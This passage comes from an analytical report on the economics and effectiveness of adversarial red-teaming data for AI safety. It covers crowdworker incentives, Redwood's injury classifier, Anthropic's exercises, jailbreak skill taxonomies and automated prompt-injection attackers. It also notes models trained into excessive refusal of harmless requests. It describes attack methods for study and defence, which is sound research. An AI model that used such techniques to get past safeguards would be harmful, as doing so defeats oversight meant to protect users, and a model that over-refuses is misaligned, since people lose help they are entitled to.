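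The method can fail if a developer reuses old human labels. Suppose the next batch comes from better seeds and half its variants are valid. A judge that is right 90 percent of the time on both valid and invalid variants will mark 50 percent as valid, which is correct. Applying the previous batch's 6-point correction would wrongly lower the estimate to 44 percent.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a correction that avoids this error. They use the human labels to estimate the judge's accuracy on valid and invalid items separately, then calculate

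θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

where p is the share that the judge marks as valid, q₁ is its accuracy on valid items and q₀ its accuracy on invalid ones. For the new batch, this gives (0.5 + 0.9 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.9 − 1) = 0.5, the right answer.

This correction is less precise. In the example with 500 human labels, its margin of error would be nearly three and a half percentage points, hardly better than using the human labels alone. By Lee and colleagues' formula, a judge that is equally accurate on both kinds of item must be right at least 85 percent of the time for the method to beat direct human labelling. If the judge is right 90 percent of the time, the method does better only when the true share is between about 17 and 83 percent. Redwood's 21 percent is just inside that range, but a failure rate of 2 percent is well outside it. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena,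 where people choose the better of two chatbot answers, and none was accurate enough. On an easier benchmark, even the small GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough.

Their correction also assumes that the judge's accuracy on valid and invalid items stays the same from one batch to the next. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that judges' accuracy changed with both the attack and the target model, and adversarial data collection changes both in every round. A developer should therefore collect a new sample of human labels each round. At Redwood's prices, 500 labels would cost about $165.

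## Pay, instructions and the range of attacks people find

Even if labellers confirm every example in a batch, the batch may consist of one trick repeated many times, or of failures too mild to matter. What writers look for depends largely on their instructions and on which examples earn them money.

### Anthropic's 2022 exercise

For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Anthropic recruited 324 crowdworkers in the United States, 307 through Mechanical Turk and 17 through the freelancing site Upwork. The workers held open-ended conversations with a chatbot and tried to make it behave badly. Anthropic assigned them at random to one of twelve models, which differed in size and safety measures. Workers described their plan before each conversation and rated their success from 0 to 4 afterwards.

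Anthropic paid Mechanical Turk workers $7.50 to $9.50 for each set of five conversations. Workers could finish at least two sets an hour and so earn at least $15 to $19 an hour. Upwork workers got $20 an hour. Anthropic estimated that it spent at least $60,000 on crowdworkers, or about $1.54 for each of the 38,961 attacks. Workers rated about 35 percent of their attacks successful, so each self-rated success cost about $4.40. Engineers' time and computing raised the total cost at least tenfold.

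After each message, the worker saw two replies from the model and chose the more harmful one. If each reply has a probability p of being harmful, independently of the other, the chance that at least one of them is harmful is

1 − (1 − p)² = 2p − p²

When failures are rare, getting two replies to each message nearly doubles the chance of finding one, for example from 5 percent to 9.75 percent. The real gain is probably smaller, because a message that produces one harmful reply is likely to produce another. Still, reading a second reply takes a worker much less time than writing a second attack. Anthropic also used workers' choices between the two replies to train a model that scores harmfulness, so even failed attacks produced training data.

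About 50 of the 324 people wrote about 80 percent of the attacks, averaging more than 600 each, while the other 270 or so averaged fewer than 30. The headcount therefore overstates how many people's ideas the dataset contains.

Some workers wrote a template for a request and submitted it repeatedly with different words filled in. Anthropic's researchers blamed the pay, since workers who finish sets faster earn more. At two sets an hour, a conversation takes six minutes. A worker who used a template to cut that to two minutes would raise their earnings from $15 to $45 an hour.

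The collection also had gaps. None of the attacks tried to get a model to write harmful code. The researchers thought that mentioning code in the instructions might have produced such attacks, but they had kept the instructions open to encourage creativity. Anthropic staff, testing informally, also found a successful type of attack that doesn't appear in the dataset.

### Paying for completion, results or time

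*Incentive-Tuning* (2026), a guide to paying participants in studies of how people make decisions with AI, distinguishes between bonuses for completing a task, bonuses for performing well and random bonuses. It advises researchers to work out which behaviour a bonus will encourage and to test the scheme on a small group first. Anthropic paid workers the same amount for each completed set of five conversations, whether the conversations were careless or inventive.

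Sheng and colleagues paid writers a bonus for each confirmed example when collecting questions about photographs. This kind of bonus gives writers a reason to put effort into every attempt, but it doesn't discourage repetition, because they earn as much for the tenth use of a successful tactic as for the first.

Paying by the hour removes the reward for rushing. Specialists in protecting people who handle harmful content advised Anthropic to pay for time instead of quotas, mainly to reduce stress. Anthropic did this for the people who reviewed finished conversations, but most of the attackers were on Mechanical Turk, where it paid by the set. Only 17 attackers came from Upwork, which is too few to show whether hourly pay reduces the use of templates.

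Some repetition would probably remain under any pay scheme. The twenty participants in *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* each received a flat $38 for a session of two hours or more, so they earned no more by working faster. They still reused successful prompts with the details changed. One participant made eight attacks, five of which followed the same pattern with a different character.

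### Redwood's borderline examples

Redwood Research gave its writers a different incentive by telling them to push the classifier's score as low as possible while keeping an injury in the text. This rewarded hinting at injuries, so their examples moved towards the edge of the definition of an injury. Redwood later wrote that it couldn't blame the writers for doing what it had asked. According to Surge AI, the rules set a minimum severity, but writers had no reason to go beyond it.

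Surge AI's account also explains the repetition. The writers' first, simple tricks all failed. After a lot of experimenting, they found several tactics that worked, then concentrated on those and close variants. This was a sensible use of their time because the target was updated only once, so a successful tactic kept working for a long time.

Redwood proposed using small batches with frequent retraining. It also proposed rewarding writers for examples with severe injuries instead of examples with low scores, which it hoped would help eliminate the blatant failures its final classifier still made.

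### Paying more for severe failures

There seems to be no published experiment in which people attacking an AI model earned more for worse failures. The closest evidence comes from software security, where companies pay outsiders to report flaws. In *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties*, Wang, Banchio and colleagues (2025) studied a July 2024 change in which Google raised the top reward for flaws in its most sensitive systems from $31,337 to $101,010 and left the lowest tier unchanged. The data covered 957 flaws that 487 people reported over two years.

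After Google raised its rewards, reports of flaws in the most sensitive systems rose by three a month. Reports of exceptional quality rose from 1.5 to 4.7 a month, and reports that Google rated as high or critical severity rose from 9.9 to 15.3. Two Google programmes with unchanged rewards had no significant increase. The total number of flaws also rose by 37 percent, but the researchers couldn't establish that the higher rewards had caused this. Some experienced participants seem to have switched from medium-value targets to high-value ones. The number of newcomers hardly changed, but a few of them were unusually productive.

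The extra reports were expensive because Google also paid more for flaws that people would have reported anyway. The average reward for a severe flaw rose from $2,292 to $7,558. Multiplying the average reward by the number of reports shows that monthly spending on severe flaws rose from about $22,600 to $115,900. Google therefore spent $93,200 more a month for 5.4 more flaws, or about $17,000 for each additional flaw, which is more than twice the new average reward. If the higher rewards caused only part of the increase in reports, each additional flaw cost even more.

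A developer collecting adversarial examples would also need people to judge severity, and those people may disagree. Anthropic had three reviewers rate the success of 1,000 attacks. Agreement between the reviewers and the original attacker, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.32 on the five-point scale and 0.49 when the researchers reduced the ratings to yes or no. The gap is partly because kappa usually counts a 3 and a 4 as a complete disagreement. Even so, a bonus that rises with every point would partly reward luck. A single bonus for failures that two labellers call blatant would be easier to apply fairly.

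The bonus for a blatant failure must also cover the extra time it takes to find one. Redwood's writers took 26 minutes with the tool to beat the final classifier, while a researcher needed about 40 minutes to produce an example with a blatant injury. At those rates, a writer paid by the example should get at least 50% more for a blatant failure, or borderline ones will still pay more per hour. The 40-minute figure comes from a single success, so the necessary bonus could be much larger.

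### Retraining after small batches

In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) had already partly tested Redwood's proposal to retrain more often. Crowdworkers wrote statements about ten short passages, and the target model had to decide whether each statement followed from the passage. One group attacked a model that the researchers retrained after every round, a second attacked a model that never changed, and a third wrote statements without any model to attack. Each group wrote 550 statements a round for 20 rounds of about a day each. Writers in the first two groups earned a bonus for every statement that fooled the model and passed a check by other workers.

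The changing model led to more varied writing. The researchers compared each statement with the most similar one in the same set, scoring shared wording out of 100. The average was 39.5 for writers who faced the changing model, 41.9 for those who faced the fixed model and 41.2 for those with no model. Writers who faced the fixed model therefore repeated themselves slightly more than those with no model, which fits Redwood's explanation of what went wrong. Writers who faced the changing model also used more distinct word pairs (25,600, compared with 24,800 for the fixed model), and their sentences grew more complex from round to round.

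Experts then wrote a separate test about the same ten passages. The model trained on statements from the changing-target group got 84.4 percent right and made 26 percent fewer errors than the one trained on ordinary statements. It also did significantly better than the one trained on attacks against the fixed model. But after each of the first four rounds, the model trained on ordinary statements was the best. Each adversarial statement also cost about twice as much as an ordinary one. On tests about other passages, all three kinds of training data gave similar results.

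This supports retraining during collection, but it doesn't show how often a developer should do it. Wallace and colleagues compared retraining every round with never retraining, and Redwood's single update lies between the two. Wallace and colleagues also chose only ten passages so that the model would improve quickly. On a broader task, 550 new examples might barely change the target model, and the writers' old tactics would still work.

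Computing time needn't prevent frequent updates to the classifier. Redwood's 4,904 tool-assisted snippets would make about ten batches of 500. Training one new classifier after each batch would take about 120 processor-hours, while training 25 versions each time and choosing among them, as Redwood did at the end, would take 3,000. A developer could train a single version between batches and choose from 25 only at the end.

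### How instructions change the results

Redwood's experience suggests that one sentence of instructions can change what writers produce. Feffer, Qian and colleagues tested this on a large scale in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026). They first reviewed 228 earlier works, 38 on red-teaming by people and 190 on automated methods. The instructions differed in thirteen ways, including the use of examples, whether they defined harm, and length, which ranged from a single line to more than five hundred words.

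The researchers then took five sets of instructions from real human red-teaming exercises, including Anthropic's. A language model rewrote each set for three kinds of harm (physical, psychological and harm to a person's autonomy) and three levels of detail, giving 45 versions. The broadest versions named only the kind of harm, the middle ones named a subcategory, and the most specific named a particular harm within that subcategory. An attacking model used each version to write 100 attacks, which a standard automated method refined against each of five target models, giving 22,500 attacks in total. Of these, 20,812 gave usable results, which a judge model classified as successful or unsuccessful.

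| Feature of the instructions | Success rate |
| --- | --- |
| Short / medium / long | 18.0% / 14.9% / 19.2% |
| Without examples / with examples | 14.4% / 21.7% |
| Without a definition of harm / with one | 18.7% / 15.1% |
| Broad / intermediate / specific | 18.3% / 16.1% / 17.3% |

The length of the instructions had the clearest statistical effect. Feffer and colleagues suggest that short instructions leave the attacker free to use what it already knows and long ones supply useful material, while medium ones restrict it without helping much. The effect of detail depended on the kind of harm. Naming a specific psychological harm raised the success rate from 20.7 to 22.7 percent, but naming a specific physical harm lowered it from 14.6 to 12.5 percent, perhaps because models' defences are strongest against the best-known dangers. The main patterns also appeared when the researchers used a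 stronger commercial model as the attacker or the target.

Rewriting instructions costs almost nothing, so even modest effects could be worth having. The study doesn't establish that including examples makes attacks more successful, but if it does, adding them would cut the number of attempts per success from about seven to between four and five. The researchers assigned the kind of harm and the level of detail, while examples and definitions came with the original five documents. This part of the study therefore compares only five sets of instructions, however many attacks the models made, and those sets differed in many other ways. All the measured factors together, including the choice of target, explained only about 10 percent of the variation in success.

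The attackers were also models following instructions written for people, and people may respond differently. Feffer and colleagues suggest that a formal definition of harm may trigger a model's safety training and make it refuse. A human writer wouldn't react that way and might submit fewer invalid examples after reading a clear definition. Conversely, the results may overstate the benefit of including examples in the instructions. The study's main measure was the success rate, so an example that led every writer to the same successful tactic would have counted as an improvement. Participants in the stereotyping study said the sample prompts had helped them get started, and wanted more relevant ones. A developer could give different examples to different writers and then check how similar their attacks are.

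Instructions also determine which failures people don't look for. Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, interviewed 22 people who build or use red-teaming datasets. Their professional backgrounds influenced whether they treated the work as open exploration or as filling set categories. When thinking about risk, they also tended to leave out who was using the model and in what setting. If a developer's instructions have the same gaps, hiring more writers won't necessarily fill them.

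### What the work does to the people who do it

The stereotyping study measured participants' distress before and after their 45 minutes of attacks. The twenty participants had attended South Korean universities outside the capital region, and they were trying to make chatbots insult people like themselves. Distress rose sharply, with an average increase slightly larger than the standard deviation of the individual changes. Participants also felt worse about how others saw their group, although their personal self-esteem didn't change significantly. Five had reactions worrying enough for the researchers to recommend further support, yet fourteen said the session was too short. The study had no comparison group doing other demanding work, so some of the distress may have come from the effort itself.

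Anthropic reported that its workers were much happier. Fifteen of the reviewers who read attacks gave 49 survey responses, averaging 0.31 for feeling upset and 0.24 for feeling ashamed on a scale from 0 to 4. These reviewers had chosen to keep working and could skip any conversation after a preview. Anthropic's surveys and informal feedback suggested that the attackers enjoyed their task, but they could pick their own topics, whereas the Korean participants had to work on a prejudice they had experienced.

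Writing attacks may be harder on people than reading them. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2025) argues that red-teamers have to imagine being someone malicious and then help create the harmful material. It cites reports of guilt, nightmares, intrusive thoughts and symptoms of post-traumatic stress among red-teamers. Many are contractors without health benefits, and confidentiality agreements can make it risky for them to talk about their work. The paper recommends routines that actors use to step out of a role, group discussions after sessions, more varied assignments and support staff who know the job. It takes these ideas from other professions and doesn't test them on red-teamers.

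Workers may not know what they are agreeing to. *Locating Risk* (2025), based on interviews with 23 people who design such tasks, reports that they lack standard procedures or clear guidance for warning workers about disturbing content. In *Worker Discretion Advised* (2025), sessions with 15 task designers, 11 workers and three representatives of crowdwork platforms revealed conflicting expectations about how to communicate the risks, including how specific a warning should be.

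Basic precautions are cheap. The Korean researchers screened out seven applicants who showed signs of trauma, watched participants for distress, let them stop at any time on full pay and offered a five-minute breathing exercise after the attacks. Adding five paid minutes to each 45-minute session would raise the time per successful attack from about 17 minutes to 19. At Redwood's rate of $37 an hour, that adds little more than a dollar per successful attack.

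Other precautions affect what a developer collects. Anthropic told its attackers to stay within their own tolerance for risk, and attacks involving child abuse, self-harm and sexual exploitation were among the less common kinds in its dataset, possibly in part because attackers chose their own topics. Bonuses for severity would instead pay people to spend more time on the most disturbing material. A developer who offers them should budget for shorter shifts and proper support, and let attackers decline a topic without losing pay.

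## Whether more examples make a more robust model

Cheaper examples save money only if training on them makes the model fail less. Redwood could test this because it had four classifiers, one trained on ordinary fiction alone and one more for each of the three rounds of attacks. Ziegler and colleagues trained each one on 166,210 snippets. They removed a random ordinary snippet for each adversarial one they added, so any improvement had to come from the kind of data, not the amount. About 11 percent of the final training set was adversarial.

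### What Redwood's classifiers gained

Writers took twice as long to beat the final classifier with the rewriting tool, and 2.2 times as long without it (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 3.5). Tool-assisted attacks took longer against each successive classifier, so the paraphrases made the model somewhat more robust than the hand-written examples alone had.

The team also ran each classifier on attacks that writers had made against the other three. Later classifiers caught more of these attacks, and the classifier trained on paraphrases again did better than the one trained only on hand-written examples. Attacks on the final classifier worked nearly as well on the earlier ones, so most of its remaining weaknesses were ones it shared with earlier classifiers and that training hadn't fixed.

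The attacks that still succeeded were somewhat milder. A researcher rated ten successful attacks on each classifier from 1 to 10 for how severe and how certain the injury was, without knowing which classifier each attack had succeeded against. The average rating fell as adversarial training increased, but only one person did the rating, and the sample was forty snippets.

Performance on ordinary text did not measurably change. The original and final classifiers each missed two of the 2,447 injuries in the test set. The estimated failure rate of the whole system fell from 3.0 to 2.2 per 100,000 sentences, which is well within the margin of error.

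Two misses are too few to reveal even a large improvement. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that training had halved the failure rate, Redwood would have needed about 800,000 to 2.3 million snippets, depending on how far the two classifiers' misses overlapped. At two labels a snippet and 33 cents a label, labelling them would have cost between $500,000 and $1.5 million. Ziegler and colleagues got cheaper evidence by comparing the classifiers at looser thresholds, where all of them miss more injuries, and still saw no meaningful difference. Adversarial training probably did little for ordinary text, but it did no visible harm.

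Severe failures also remained. The paper describes one in which a character unambiguously dies, which a researcher found after about an hour with the tool. The later example that took 40 minutes was just as explicit, and the classifier gave it a 0.10 percent chance of containing an injury, below the final threshold of 0.18 percent.

### Why the classifier stayed breakable

After publishing the paper, the Redwood team wrote that they had fallen well short of a filter that never fails and that their first announcement had been too positive. They didn't think they had shown that adversarial training fails, because their own training choices could explain the result. They blamed the mild examples, the infrequent retraining and the size of the classifier.

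The 304-million-parameter classifier didn't learn much from about 6,000 adversarial examples. The team tested it on tool-assisted rewrites that it hadn't trained on, about two-thirds of which contained an injury. At a threshold of 50 percent, it classified more than 99 percent of the rewrites as harmless. But at the strict threshold of 0.18 percent, it missed very few injuries in the same kind of text, so it must have scored most of them between 0.18 and 50 percent. Those scores are high enough to block a sentence at the strict threshold, but a model that had learned to recognise injuries should have scored them much higher.

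Scores like these fit Redwood's suspicion that the classifier had mainly learned to give higher injury scores to text that looked like the team's attacks. A slight increase is enough to cross a threshold of 0.18 percent, but it wouldn't help the classifier detect injuries in ordinary fiction. The tool's odd word choices can't be the whole explanation, since unaided attacks slowed down just as much. But the classifier had trained on unaided attacks too, so it could have learned their style. A better test would time new writers, using their own methods, on both the original and final classifiers. Redwood's researchers did use different tactics from the contractors, and found explicit deaths that the classifier missed, but nobody timed them on the original classifier.

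A reader pointed out that GPT-3 recognised the injury in the 40-minute example when told to go through the text step by step. A member of the team replied that this was unsurprising, because the researcher had built the example to beat a particular classifier. The relevant measure for GPT-3 is how long it takes to find a failure by attacking it directly. The reply is correct, but the reader's result shows that the text wasn't inherently hard to understand. This supports the view that the classifier was too weak for the job.

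Ziegler and colleagues expected larger classifiers to do substantially better, but thought they would still face much the same problem because the best models of 2022 still misunderstood many things. The team concluded that it had picked the wrong kind of task. Its classifier could fail simply by not understanding a sentence, while the catastrophes Redwood worries about require an AI system to do something difficult. For future work, the team wanted tasks in which only a capable model could fail.

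### What attack time measures

Doubling the attack time was a modest return for Redwood's spending. At Redwood's inferred prices, the adversarial training data cost about $39,000 and raised the cost of a tool-assisted attack by $8. A reader of the first announcement had hoped for an increase of many orders of magnitude, and suspected that the first doubling is much cheaper than later ones.

Suppose each further doubling of the time a writer with the tool needs to beat the classifier takes as many examples as the first, and the cost per example doubles each time. Six more doublings would cost about $5 million and raise that time to about 28 hours. The real cost could be lower. One of Redwood's researchers expected much larger models to learn far more from each example.

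The 26-minute average also depends heavily on who is attacking. Redwood's contractors relied on a few tactics, and someone with a better one might need only a few minutes. In real use, an attacker who finds a working attack can share it, so a whole community may need to spend the 26 minutes only once. The average also gives a hint of an old wound the same weight as an explicit death.

The case for measuring how long attacks take is that the alternatives are worse. Counting missed injuries would have cost at least $500,000. Judging by the number of confirmed rewrites, the timed attacks on all four classifiers took between 330 and 460 hours, or $12,000 to $17,000, and they clearly showed a difference between the original classifier and the final one. Replaying old attacks is cheaper still, but it doesn't let attackers adapt. The final classifier resisted most attacks on its predecessors, but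 a writer could still beat it in under half an hour, so a developer who had tested it only on old attacks would have greatly overestimated its robustness.

Comparing the attack times of two classifiers is also more reliable than using either time alone. If the same people attack both with the same tool, their skill affects both times. The classifiers must block text about equally often, though, because a developer can always make attacks take longer by lowering the threshold for blocking. Redwood's classifier blocked 25.5 percent of harmless text before adversarial training and 24.5 percent after it.

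*Constitutional Classifiers* describes Anthropic's test of a prototype guarded chatbot. The company offered up to $15,000 for a single method that would get the chatbot to answer ten forbidden questions. About 183 people made a serious attempt, spending an estimated 4,720 hours (90 percent interval 3,242 to 7,417), and none of their 113 reports showed answers to all ten in even half the detail that an unguarded model gives. But the prototype also refused about 44 percent of the ordinary traffic on Anthropic's chat service, too much for a usable product.

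The definition of success matters just as much. Nine reports gave more than half the detail sought on more than six questions, so the time per partial success was far shorter than 4,720 hours. Anthropic paid $95,000, or about $20 per estimated hour of attack, compared with the $139 an hour that Zhang and colleagues paid experts.

### A randomised comparison with ordinary data

Redwood compared adversarial examples with ordinary ones it already had, but a developer starting from nothing has to decide which kind to pay for. *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* (Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues, 2021) reports a randomised trial of that choice. The study took seven months and cost about $50,000.

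The researchers randomly assigned crowdworkers to three groups. One group wrote questions to fool the language model BERT, one wrote questions to fool ELECTRA, a slightly stronger model, and one wrote ordinary questions with no model to fool. All three worked from the same 10,000 passages, each the first hundred words of a Wikipedia article. Workers earned 75 cents for five questions, and those in the first two groups earned another 15 cents for every question the model got wrong. Each group wrote about 50,000 questions.

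Kaushik and colleagues then built training sets of equal size. For BERT, one set held the 11,330 questions that had fooled it. A second held a random sample of questions from the same writers, whether or not they had fooled BERT, and a third held ordinary questions. The number of questions on each passage was the same across the three sets. They trained three kinds of model on each set, ten times each.

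The table shows results for RoBERTa, an improved version of BERT. Each score is the percentage of answers that exactly matched the key, averaged over the tests in that column. The adversarial tests are the three AdversarialQA sets, and the twelve other datasets range from biomedical questions to trivia. The pay column leaves out the cost of checking.

| Training questions | Writers' pay per question | Adversarial tests | Twelve other datasets | Twelve other datasets, after adding 23,100 existing questions to the training set |
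| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | $0.15 | 24.3 | 43.9 | 47.7 |
| Random choice from writers trying to fool BERT | $0.19 | 33.5 | 42.6 | 47.0 |
| Only those that fooled BERT | $0.70 | 32.8 | 38.0 | 42.2 |

Training on adversarial questions made models much better at answering other adversarial questions but slightly worse on other tests. The losses were bigger for weaker models. BERT did significantly better on nine of the twelve datasets when trained on ordinary questions than when trained on adversarial ones. An ELECTRA model trained on questions written to fool ELECTRA did no better on the adversarial tests than one trained on ordinary questions.

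The bottom row is the most surprising. Questions that fooled BERT cost nearly four times as much as random ones from the same writers and trained a worse model. Bartolo and colleagues' fastest way of collecting fooling questions also produced the assisted model that did worst on the hard test. Writers' mistakes may be part of the reason. If a writer marks the wrong answer, a model that answers correctly appears to have been fooled, so choosing the fooling questions also selects for errors. Kaushik and colleagues had other workers check only about 20 percent of the questions, and threw out all the work of writers who were wrong too often. Properly confirmed examples might have done better, but they would have cost more than 70 cents each.

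Writers who were trying to fool BERT also asked fewer questions about dates and people, and more that required arithmetic. In samples of a hundred, 18 of the random adversarial questions and 11 of those that fooled BERT needed numerical reasoning, compared with 7 of the ordinary ones. Of the twelve outside datasets, adversarial training helped RoBERTa most on DROP, another adversarially collected dataset. Its score there rose from 24.4 to 38.1 with the random adversarial questions.

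The training data had shifted towards BERT's weak points and away from the questions people usually ask. Kaushik and colleagues suggest giving writers an existing question to edit until the model gets it wrong, which should keep the subject matter closer to that of ordinary questions. Redwood's rewriting tool worked this way.

### Why many rounds did better

The 20-round experiment by Wallace and colleagues seems to contradict this, because the model trained on attacks against a changing target clearly beat the one trained on ordinary statements.

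The two experiments used similar amounts of data. Wallace and colleagues collected 11,000 statements per group, and Kaushik and colleagues trained on 11,330 questions. But the statements covered ten passages and the questions covered 3,412, so each passage got about 1,100 statements in the first study and 3.3 questions in the second. By the time ordinary writers have produced 1,100 statements about the same hundred or so words, they have covered the obvious points, and another ordinary statement adds almost nothing. A writer who has to beat the latest model must look for something new. When each passage has only about three questions, obvious questions are still useful.

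Kaushik and colleagues also never updated their target model, so their study resembles the first round of Wallace and colleagues' study, when ordinary data still did better than adversarial data. Ordinary data stayed ahead in that study until there were about 220 statements per passage. On passages that the writers hadn't worked on, Kaushik and colleagues found that adversarial data did slightly worse, and Wallace and colleagues found no clear advantage for any method.

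Both results can therefore be right. Adversarial collection helps when a developer has a narrow task, has already used up the easy examples and keeps retraining the target. It helps much less on a broad task with a fixed target. Even in the favourable case, a fair test would compare 11,000 adversarial statements with 22,000 ordinary ones, because adversarial statements cost twice as much. The experiment didn't include that comparison.

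Redwood's project was closer to the unfavourable case. People can get hurt in fiction in thousands of ways, and Redwood updated the target only once during each of the two rounds in which people wrote the attacks. Based on the question-answering results, one would expect more resistance to similar attacks and no gain on ordinary text, which is what Redwood got. But it started with plenty of ordinary data, which probably protected it from losses. In the question-answering study, adding existing questions to the random adversarial ones cut the gap on the outside datasets from 1.3 points to 0.7.

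### Quantity and variety with larger models

Those experiments used models with a few hundred million parameters, and larger models seem to learn more from the same examples. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Anthropic trained classifiers of five sizes on equal amounts of data, and detection of attacks improved consistently with size. Larger training sets also helped substantially, and a wider range of automatic transformations, such as translating or rewording a prompt, generally helped too. Before settling on classifiers, the team had tried to train harmful behaviour out of the chatbot itself using successful attacks, but the training didn't carry over reliably, for example from ordinary text to computer code.

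In *Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs*, Garcia-Gasulla, Tormos and colleagues (2025) compared quantity with variety more directly. They collected 2,949 harmful requests and put them into about 20 styles of jailbreak, which gave 61,830 prompts. They then trained four chatbots with 7 to 72 billion parameters. For each prompt that had worked on a chatbot, they trained that chatbot with a refusal as the better answer and its own unsafe reply as the worse one. All the tests used subjects and jailbreak styles absent from training.

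Training cut the success rate of attacks by 10 to 30 percent, and for three of the four models most of the benefit came from the first 2,000 examples. The smallest model kept improving steadily with more examples. Computing cost only about $3 for a small model and $20 for a large one. The model's maker mattered more than its size, since an 8-billion-parameter Llama became safer after 1,000 examples than a 72-billion-parameter Qwen.

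The researchers also varied the number of jailbreak styles in the training data from one to twelve, and the number of subjects from one to six. More variety sometimes helped, but not significantly, and the number of examples had a stronger effect. They note that this conflicts with earlier work.

In this experiment, twelve wrappers around the harmful requests were not much better than one. That doesn't justify buying thousands of variants of one attack, because a larger training set contained more harmful requests as well as more prompts, so the examples still differed in what they asked for. The experiment could also have missed small benefits from variety, because a judge model scored all the answers. On a sample of 1,000, it agreed with human labels 78 percent of the time, slightly more often than the people agreed with each other.

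Training on too many examples can make a model refuse harmless requests. After training on nearly 4,000 examples, the 70-billion-parameter Llama began refusing more than 20 percent of harmless requests that sounded dangerous. With 50,000, the 8-billion-parameter Llama refused up to 35 percent of such requests, and up to 70 percent of those in a harder set. The large Qwen showed no such increase even with 100,000. A developer who measures only the success rate of attacks would count these refusals as progress, because attacks never succeed on a model that refuses everything.

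Dabas, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Déjà Vu*, came to the opposite conclusion about variety. They broke published jailbreaks down into their component techniques, which they call skills. Papers from November 2022 to November 2024 yielded 16,901 skills, many nearly the same, which they reduced to about 397. They built this dictionary from attacks published before 15 August 2024 and used it to describe later ones. On average, five to seven known skills were enough to account for a skill in a new attack.

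Dabas and colleagues then trained two chatbots, of 7 and 8 billion parameters, on prompts that combined several skills. The chatbots resisted unseen attacks better when the training covered more skills. Training on prompts that each combined more skills also protected them better against complicated attacks. The researchers conclude that robustness depends on this coverage and not just on model size or the amount of data.

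The two studies may disagree because they count different things. Two jailbreak styles can rely on the same skills, so going from four styles to eight may add little that the model hasn't seen. If skills are the right unit, people should spend their time finding new ones and let machines combine them, since 397 skills already make 78,606 pairs. An expert's successful attack cost $52 in 2026, so one example of each skill would cost about $21,000. But the skill dictionary comes from academic papers, whose authors read and borrow from one another, and attackers who never publish may reuse skills less.

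Some evidence suggests that unfamiliar strategies still work. *Lifelong Safety Alignment for Language Models* (2025) describes an attacking model that started from ideas in jailbreak research and then trained to find new ones. After one round of training, it succeeded on 73 percent of attempts against one chatbot that other researchers had hardened against jailbreaks. Its attacks also worked 57 percent of the time on a second hardened chatbot.

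Nobody seems to have directly compared, at equal cost, a few varied human examples with many variants made from even fewer human examples. Rapid Response showed that a classifier learns more from a thousand variants of an attack than from a thousand copies of it, but it didn't include a classifier trained on new human attacks. At Redwood's prices, $13,000 buys either 1,000 examples from unaided writers or 100 such examples and about 7,450 confirmed variants of them. To test this, a developer could train one classifier on each set and have new writers attack both. If it measured attack times about as precisely as Redwood did, the whole comparison would cost roughly $33,000, less than Redwood spent on its adversarial training data.

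## Automated attackers and the work left for people

Paraphrasing produces variants of attacks that already work, but somebody has to find the first one. An automated attacker can do that too. The developer gives an attacking model a goal, such as getting a chatbot to insult its user. The attacking model writes an input, the target model answers, and a judge model scores the answer. The process repeats, and the scores guide what the attacking model writes next.

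### A model in the writer's place

In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) used one language model to write questions meant to draw offensive replies from another, and a classifier to detect them. They found tens of thousands of offensive replies from a chatbot with 280 billion parameters. They also searched for leaked training data and personal contact details, and extended the method from single questions to whole conversations.

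One of their methods was reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model so that it produces more of whatever earns a reward. The reward came from the classifier. An attacker trained on reward alone tends to find one question that works and repeat it, so the training also penalises it for moving too far from the way it wrote before. In general form, the attacker maximises

J = E[R] − β·KL(π ‖ π₀)

where E[R] is the average reward, π is the attacker, π₀ is the same model before training, and KL measures how far apart the two are. A high β keeps the questions natural and varied. A low β gives more successes but also more repetition.

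An automated attacker needs only a goal and a way to recognise success, so in principle it can find a tactic that nobody has tried. Many still begin with human ideas. *AMT-X* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), for example, gave its attacking model a library of 31 techniques taken from published work.

### Redwood's failed attacker

Ziegler and colleagues at Redwood tried to train an attacker against their injury classifier. Perez and colleagues had a separate classifier to supply the reward, but Redwood's best injury classifier was the one under attack. Redwood therefore trained two classifiers on somewhat different data and rewarded a language model for writing snippets that the two scored very differently, since at least one of the scores had to be wrong.

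The team tried two training methods and dropped both without measuring the results rigorously. The mistake was often a false alarm, in which one classifier flagged an injury in a harmless snippet and the other correctly did not. The attacker's snippets were also too similar to one another.

The false alarms are unsurprising given the classifiers' error rates. In the test set, Redwood's original classifier blocked about 24,900 harmless snippets but missed only two injuries. If both kinds of mistake earn the same reward, an attacker will mostly find the common kind. Rewarding only missed injuries would have required an automatic way to tell which snippets contained an injury.

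Lack of variety is still a problem. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) describes an experiment in which two automated attackers, PISmith and RL-Hammer, attacked the same small model on 560 tasks for AI agents. PISmith succeeded on 69 percent of the tasks and produced 7,132 working attacks, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33 percent and produced 4,282. The researchers retrained the model separately on each collection, then tried three new attacks. In the worst case, the model trained on PISmith's larger collection failed on 19 of 40 difficult tasks, and the one trained on RL-Hammer's failed on 11.

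With only 40 tasks, that gap could be chance, but the larger collection produced the weaker defence in three of the four set-ups. The researchers think this is partly because automated attackers reuse a successful technique with new wording. Both tools had checks to encourage variety, but the checks compared wording, so superficial changes passed.

The researchers' own system, PIPETTE, sorts successful attacks by technique and gives an extra reward for a new technique. Standard attacks succeeded against the trained agent less than half a percent of the time on average. Attackers that kept rewriting their text for about 250 tries still succeeded on up to 10 percent of the 40 difficult tasks. PIPETTE also trains the agent to check whether each action serves the user's request, so the variety of attacks can't explain all of the agent's resistance.

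### The no-free-lunch argument

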